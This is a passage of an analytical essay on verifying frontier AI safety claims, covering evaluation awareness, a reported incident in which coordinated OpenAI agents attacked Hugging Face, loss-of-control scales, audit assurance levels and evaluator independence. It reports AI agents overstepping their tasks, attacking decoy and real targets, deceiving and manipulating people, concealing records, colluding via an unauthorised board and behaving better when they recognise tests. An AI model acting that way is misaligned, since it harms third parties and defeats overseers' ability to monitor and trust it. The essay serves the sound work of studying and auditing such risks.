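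OpenAI replies that it didn't train Astra on decoys like the ones in the test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It also built the tests that include warnings and blocked commands after Astra had finished training, so the improvement on those tests is some evidence that Astra learned a general lesson. AISI's result still supports Greenblatt's objection, since a model that had fully learned to respect the limits of its task shouldn't do worse than its predecessor when a different tester changes the scenario. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* goes further and rejects any general claim about alignment that a company bases on rates from everyday tasks.

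### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can distort all of these rates. In a joint 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3, an OpenAI model, not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and their experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model noticing the test.

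Suppose a model recognises a share w of its test runs. If it oversteps at the rate r₁ in those runs and r₀ in the rest, the tester measures

w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₀.

If a model recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured rate of overstepping will be half the true rate. A careful reader can allow for that. But if a model oversteps in a fifth of real situations and recognises 99 percent of its tests, the measured rate will be 0.2 percent. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate will be zero however often it oversteps elsewhere. More runs won't help then, because a well-behaved model and a model that only behaves well in tests would produce the same results.

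Testers usually estimate w by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 percent of Astra's runs and 27.7 percent of GPT-5.5's when both models reasoned at length. With the longest reasoning, Astra made them in 50.6 percent of runs. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way. The true share of runs in which Astra recognised the test may be higher, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

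A more realistic test should reduce the problem, but it did not eliminate it when OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. A language model simulated the tools, and Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued every task. A judge comparing Astra's replays with the originals mistook the replay for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work, which came from several models.

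OpenAI then left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but the exclusion works only if the models mention their suspicions of being tested.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it believes nobody will be harmed. AISI calls this the main limitation of its Astra results, and OpenAI notes that the results would be much weaker evidence of how Astra behaves outside simulations if it attacked only when it correctly judged a target to be simulated.

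But a model can wrongly conclude that it is in a simulation. In July Irregular gave OpenAI's models an exercise with a fictional target whose name matched a real website. The exercise was connected to the internet by mistake, and a model exploited the real site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. A rule of "attack only what is simulated" is therefore dangerous in an agent that can't reliably tell simulated targets from real ones. Raters should treat misconduct in a suspected simulation as a warning, but not as a measure of how often the agent would misbehave in real use.

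### The Hugging Face incident and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked, which METR thought more likely than an attempt to steal the answers.

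The agents were reading each other's messages, so the 700 cases out of 1,200 are closer to a single event than to 700 separate ones, and 58 percent is not a misconduct rate based on 1,200 independent runs. The incident also involved how agents behave when they find each other, which tests of one agent at a time can't measure.

OpenAI's earlier publications gave little warning of this. Its High rating for cyberattack covered only ability, and its earlier system cards had graded the severity of misaligned behaviour in ordinary coding work. Its later tests show that results from ordinary work would have been falsely reassuring, because the same model can behave well in almost all such work and still behave badly when a task is nearly impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol received a serious flag in 0.135 percent of the replayed coding tasks, but attacked the decoy in 55.4 percent of the hardest cyber tasks.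 The two tests count different things, but that alone cannot explain a gap of about 400 times.

Testers might have anticipated the problem if they had run something like the decoy test before July. The cyber exercises behind it already existed, but nobody had thought to put a forbidden shortcut next to them and count how often agents took it. The same is true of contact between agents. In a later test with a simulated message board, GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed improper instructions on it in 52 percent. Astra engaged in 27 percent and followed none. But OpenAI says its published tests still don't measure a behavior it had noticed internally, communication between agents that work for the same user in its Codex coding software.

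After the incident, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that models must pass before its staff can use them. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

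The decision shows that evidence about propensity can stop a release even though the Preparedness Framework has no level for it. It was also expensive, which makes it more credible than a favourable score. But without a published level, outsiders can't tell how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to overstep its instructions for OpenAI to hold it back, or whether the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the same standard before its release in November. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, AISI found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra solved its most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes. That result measures ability, so it can't show whether OpenAI had fixed the overstepping.

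### Attempts to turn conduct into levels

xAI has stated a threshold for conduct as a rate. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 accepts a model for release if it is dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. An outsider can rerun the test and compare the result with the limit, which is more than OpenAI's words "many" and "hardened" allow. But the limit is very lenient, since a model that lies in 49 percent of the cases passes. MASK also measures what a model says, and an agent could be honest on it and still attack a system outside its task.

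Other scales rate the damage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who work at Apollo Research, propose three degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They looked through 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and found 40. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then drew two boundaries:

- **Deviation** is an event that people can contain easily and that costs less than about $1.4 billion, a limit adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.
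- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually do so. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. The other four belong here.

The degrees are supposed to reflect both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, but Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both. Their chart therefore has two axes but only one measurement. An event that costs little but is impossible to stop has no clear place on it. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect stand-in and that the boundaries aren't exact.

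These degrees help an emergency planner decide how large a response to prepare, but they are much less useful for rating an agent, because the outcome depends partly on luck. The July incident at AISI would count as a Deviation, since nobody found any harm. If the maintainer had accepted the code and millions of computers had installed it, the same conduct might have reached the next degree. Stix and colleagues don't treat Deviations as loss of control, though they accept that some may be early warnings.

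The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, grades the warning signs instead. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven indicators, including deception, manipulation, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Five warning levels sit above a baseline of zero:

| Level | Condition, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
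| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across different uses, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections don't work, and there is harm at scale |

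The July incident exposes a weakness in this scale, because one honest rater could assign it level 1 and another level 4. The incident happened in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agent deceived people, tried to manipulate the maintainer and obtained accounts it wasn't supposed to have, all three of which are indicators. It also edited the record to conceal what it had done. Level 4 joins its conditions with "and/or", so a rater could assign that level on these grounds alone.

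Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, though they write that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments and in real use. Their levels describe the state of the world, so a company can't use them to decide whether a particular model is ready for release, because the level would be the same for every model.

### Limiting permissions instead of rating conduct

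Stix and colleagues argue that measures of capability and propensity are not yet mature enough to base governance on. Experts disagree about which abilities and tendencies an AI system would need to cause a loss of control. Even where they agree on a broad ability, they disagree about its parts, such as whether a system must be able to copy itself to be dangerous. Nobody knows at what point each ability becomes dangerous, and companies use different proxies for that point. Some abilities may be dangerous only in combination, but thresholds usually cover each one separately.

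They propose that governments and companies control an agent's surroundings in the meantime by deciding where people may use it, what it can reach and what it may do there. For example, an agent that sorts a military archive needs to read files, but it doesn't need to send email. If the agent has no access to email, nobody has to know how often it would misuse email.

The July incident supports this argument. AISI's agents could reach real people only because AISI had given them open internet access, and a human reviewer stopped the worst attempt. AISI has since decided to restrict that access and to monitor its tests as they run, neither of which requires knowing any model's true rate of misconduct. AISI concludes in its report that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

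But the same incident shows why permissions can't replace ratings. AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Deciding which permissions are safe requires estimating what a model can do and is likely to try. Stix and colleagues also admit that limiting permissions makes an agent less useful, so companies will be under pressure to relax the limits. They acknowledge, too, that a future system might persuade people to lift the limits or find a way round them.

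A rough measure of propensity can be good enough for such decisions even if it can't support a certificate. AISI's test with clearer instructions gives a company a strong reason to state explicitly that the internet is out of bounds, and the two violations that remained are a reason to block internet access as well. The test doesn't establish how often Astra would attack a real target.

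## What independent verification requires

An outsider who wants to verify a danger rating needs access to the evidence behind it, the skill to judge that evidence, funding that doesn't depend on the result, and permission to publish. Researchers proposed standards for all of these in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. By November, the two companies had partly kept that promise, with evaluators they had chosen themselves.

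### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. The grade is separate from the verdict, so an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level of assurance | Duration | Access | Scope | Assumption about honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | One system and the decisions about it | The company's statements are largely true |
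| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Any system, process or decision | The company may hide things, but the monitoring works |
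| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and inspections at short notice | The whole company, including its hardware | The company may be cheating with ample resources |

AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached when the proposal came out. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

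By rough estimates, an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. Price is therefore a weak reason for a large developer to refuse an audit, though staff time and release delays would add to the cost.

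### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company called Marlow claims that its new model is below its critical cyber level. Marlow defines this level much as OpenAI does, as the ability to build working attacks on many hardened systems. It has run 40 tests.

At AAL-1, a small team gets three weeks with the model. The team gives the model hacking tasks to attempt with the safety filters off, reads the model's reasoning, and compares Marlow's policy with the documents Marlow provides. If the model breaks into several hardened systems, the claim is immediately in doubt. If it doesn't, the team can report only that it found no evidence of the ability in three weeks. The model might have succeeded with tools that the team didn't have time to build, and Marlow might have a stronger, undisclosed internal version.

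At AAL-2, the auditor spends months at Marlow. It reads the record of the meeting that approved the rating, interviews the staff who ran the tests and looks inside the model for signs of sandbagging. It also checks that the model it is testing is the one customers use, and reruns a sample of the 40 tests. Suppose Marlow misreported four of them and the auditor reruns eight, chosen at random. The chance that the eight include at least one of the four is

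1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.61.

The auditor would therefore miss all four misreported tests about two times in five. If Marlow left a 41st test off the list, perhaps one in which the model did break into a hardened system, no sample from the list would include it. An employee might mention it in an interview, but the auditor at this level isn't looking for a cover-up.

At AAL-3, the auditor can ask for any record and watches major decisions as Marlow makes them, so hiding a test becomes much harder. The auditor also compares Marlow's computing power with the work Marlow says it did. Suppose they agree that the auditor will investigate any unexplained use above 1 percent of the total. A secret training run that used 5 percent would trigger an investigation, but a short one that improved the model's hacking skills with 0.2 percent would not. The auditor could also miss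 a deception if somebody had tampered with the monitoring software.

At AAL-4, the hardware produces records that Marlow can't secretly alter. Several audit teams work separately, inspectors arrive unannounced, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting computing power that the company hasn't accounted for. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat. The auditor could still miss a trick nobody had thought of or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

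Even at AAL-4, Marlow's claim could be false without anyone having lied. The levels mostly remove ways for a company to deceive its auditor, but the model may still have an ability that neither of them managed to elicit.

### What the testers can see

Assurance levels describe a whole audit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade only what a company gives the people who test its model for dangerous abilities:

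| Access level | The model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Testers send prompts and read the replies and reasoning, including from versions that don't refuse | Topics in the training data, the standing instructions to the model, assertions about the company's own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Testers also see the probability of each next token and can train the model further on their own data | A detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
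| AL3, white-box | Testers can inspect and change the model's internal states | Full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The second level, grey-box access, lets a tester calculate the probability of a rare output without having to sample it. Suppose a dangerous command consists of three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole command is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 10,000. A tester with black-box access would need about 10,000 attempts on average to see it once, while one with grey-box access can calculate the figure almost immediately. Further training can also help by bringing out an ability that the model's safety training has suppressed.

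Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when a release depends on the result. They think companies could offer AL2 now. But they found no case of outside evaluators using white-box access on a closed commercial model, and testers have often had far less time than any of the levels require. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it.

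Deeper access carries some risk for the company. A tester who sees token probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers reach it through an interface, which is how many outside testers already work.

### Who pays and who chooses

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised such evaluators six days earlier. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They set out five conditions:

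- **Independence:** no AI company owns or governs the evaluator, has other significant business with it, or makes payment depend on what it finds.
- **Several evaluators:** a company brings in more than one organisation, each with expertise in its field, and lets them say where they disagree.
- **Openness:** evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access after a short, limited process of redaction, and can speak directly to the company's board.
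- **Protection:** a company can't punish an evaluator for unflattering results, by suing it or by causing its funding to dry up.
- **Access:** evaluators see what the company's own senior risk staff see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Several signatories run evaluation organisations, which stand to gain if companies accept these conditions. One of them heads Transluce, which signed an agreement with OpenAI two months later. That interest doesn't make the conditions wrong, and most of the conditions resemble rules that already apply to financial auditors.

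METR comes close to meeting the first condition. It states in *Featured Research*, on its website, that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. It therefore still depends on these companies' cooperation, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was further from the letter's standard. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the company named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two firms have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A harsh report could therefore put that joint business at risk, as well as the evaluation fee.

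According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include independence, for example owning no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. METR meets the funding condition, but Accenture doesn't.

Brundage and colleagues accept that the audited company may pay the auditor at the lower assurance levels. At AAL-2, they want auditors to have several sources of income and to wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay. They also propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for the most agreeable auditor, which contractors can do under the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification.

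It would help if developers did not choose their own auditors, even if they still paid for the audits. For example, every large developer could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. A company could not then reward a lenient auditor with more work.

### Staff who speak to evaluators

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. This access let METR establish facts about the 1,200 agents and their message board that would have been very hard to find from public information. But records are rarely clear without explanation, and the investigators also relied on staff who could answer questions.

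Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

The researchers published their account on 8 October, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces much of it. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but had not specified which communications it meant and had put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking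 too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI gave a different account the next day. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter had covered, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

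thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that falls between the two accounts. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements who is right. A policy on sensitive information is legitimate, and a company may have good reasons not to describe a breach in public. But OpenAI hasn't produced evidence that an outsider could check. Whoever is right, the dismissals can make it harder to verify OpenAI's claims. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and an employee who is unsure what the rules allow will probably say less than they permit.

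Before an audit begins, the company and the auditor could agree on written rules for what staff may discuss, who settles doubtful cases and what happens after an honest mistake. Employees would then know what they could say, and the company could more easily show that somebody had broken the rules.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened. METR's *Updates* describe a test, published on 22 October, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses. In November, OpenAI signed another agreement with METR.

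### What became of the embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to agree on terms with outside reviewers. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in its negotiations and announced an agreement with METR on 15 October (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

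OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the terms for Apollo Research, which allow a comparison:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records that bear on Apollo's questions |
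| Publication | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, including of evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

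The row on staff comes partly from UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch.

OpenAI's rule about staff has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But the rule gives the company some control over evidence that only its employees have. If a researcher tells Apollo that a manager hurried a safety test, and no document records it, OpenAI can decline to confirm this. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the researcher said.

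thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's own description supports this reading. The company wrote that evaluators would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. It also called the agreements a first phase, so later ones may go further.

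OpenAI's other three agreements cover different questions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help find faults during training. It will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

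METR's position at Anthropic resembles AAL-2, with some of the breadth of AAL-3. The team can look across the company and talk freely to staff, but it cannot see the models' architecture, and AAL-3 requires full access to the models. The length of Apollo's four-month engagement fits AAL-2, but Apollo will assess only four claims, such as whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers.

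Earlier reviews depended more on what the company provided, whereas an evaluator with a company laptop can find documents it would not have known to request. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) describes a later review, in which METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

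Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which a regulator stations inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less authority. A bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, and the regulator can order changes. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and it can publish its findings but can't order changes.

Evaluators with less access also have a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights. Anthropic may only want to see careful work first, but a reviewer can't be sure that harsh findings won't hurt its chances.

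### Whether outside findings change anything

An audit protects people only if someone acts on its findings. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues studied what happens after outsiders report a problem. They collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of those met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

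For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these involved binding action.

The 86 percent probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A change counted as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding, so a company that quietly fixed a fault, or already knew about it, would count as not having responded. Casper also helped write the proposals for assurance levels and access levels, so he has argued for stronger oversight elsewhere. But the figure shows that an outsider usually can't find out whether a company fixed a reported problem. GAO's procedure for weapons avoids this by having managers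 respond in writing, and AI companies could do the same with little effort.

There is also little evidence that any audit procedure works. Kim, Kuehnert and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested one on two ordinary AI systems in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). An assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people a system affects, collects documents and code, and rates each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor rates how the team worked separately from what it produced. The lowest of the four overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so an assessor who couldn't see enough can record that.

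The researchers interviewed four employees about a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm, and seven people about a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. The firm had already abandoned its tool. According to the interviews, managers had pushed for the tool to show that they were doing something with AI, and the team had built "something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who used the system had no way to learn how it affected people who needed homes.

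The procedure found real problems, though the researchers carried it out themselves and didn't compare it with any other method. They also didn't collect data, code or performance results from either system, so they tested only the interview-based half of the procedure. Six outside experts mostly thought it would be usable. One found it less suitable for general-purpose AI, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic build, and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party check. The accounting firm PwC, whose industry sells such checks, helped fund the work.

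### What the law requires

A law can require a company to publish information, follow its own safety framework, or let an outsider check the company. These duties are easy to confuse because a company that publishes a lot can appear to have been audited.

| | Publish | Follow its own framework | Accept an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Summaries where needed, with full reports to the EU's AI Office | Yes | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions |
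| California's SB 53 | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Yes | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Summaries of the audits | The auditor checks compliance | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | Voluntary |

The EU's code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. They must give evaluators "appropriate" access, which is described only in general terms, although under the code 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring at least AL1, but acknowledge that other readings are possible.

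California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to involve any. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, and that government bodies can then check their claims.

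SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, the federal government or a manager with the power to act. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells METR about a danger may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

Two other California bills would help determine who is competent to audit, which a requirement to be audited does not settle. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, required developers to hire an auditor.

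According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, the law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The institute that Brundage directs endorsed the bill.

A compliance audit wouldn't necessarily test Marlow's claim. If Marlow's framework says it will run 40 tests and have a committee review the results, an auditor could confirm that it did both. Marlow would then pass even if the tests were too easy or the critical level was too high. Such an audit can catch a company that ignores its own rules, but it is much less useful when the rules themselves are weak. Under the EU's code, outsiders test the model itself, which comes closer to testing the claim.

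The White House accord of 29 September is the weakest of these. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". It is voluntary and does not specify who pays, what the auditor sees or who receives the report. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four agreements.

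### Secrecy, capture and the shortage of auditors

Companies have real secrets to protect. An evaluator who works for several developers could accidentally carry ideas from one to another, and a leaked description of a safeguard could help an attacker get around it. Other industries deal with this through clean rooms, where outsiders read documents they can't take away, and through rules that limit each auditor to one part of the business.

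Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model on them. In a pilot described by MINT Research, three Google DeepMind employees wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Anthropic and AISI have tried software that hides both the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

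These methods don't settle what an auditor may publish. A fact about how a company trained its model can be both a trade secret and the main reason to think the model is dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to mark each redaction and let the auditor say whether it affects the conclusion, as METR's terms at Anthropic allow. When a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

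The shortage of auditors is harder to solve quickly. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated the Hugging Face incident, placed six people at Anthropic and agreed to two assessments at OpenAI. If its methods miss a problem, they may miss it at both companies. Large consulting firms have more staff but tend to have other business with AI companies, as Accenture does. A law that requires audits before enough independent auditors exist could therefore lead companies to use weak ones. The eighteen months between the signing of SB 315 and its first audits give new organisations some time to form, and the audit requirement gives them customers from a fixed date.

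More auditors won't help if they come to depend on the companies they check. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which the auditor would fear more than losing one client. The letter's condition that a company use several evaluators also helps, because an evaluator who overlooks a problem risks another evaluator finding it.

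Testing methods also lag behind the models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier tests treated a model like a chatbot, asking it questions as a user would. Such a test shows little about an agent that works for 29 hours with its own tools. An audit can also go out of date when the company adds a tool, loosens a filter or retrains the model. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. For Marlow, the auditor might write that the finding applies to this version of the model, with these tools, until the next round of training. Marlow couldn't cite the audit for a later model, and its customers would know when to ask for a new audit.
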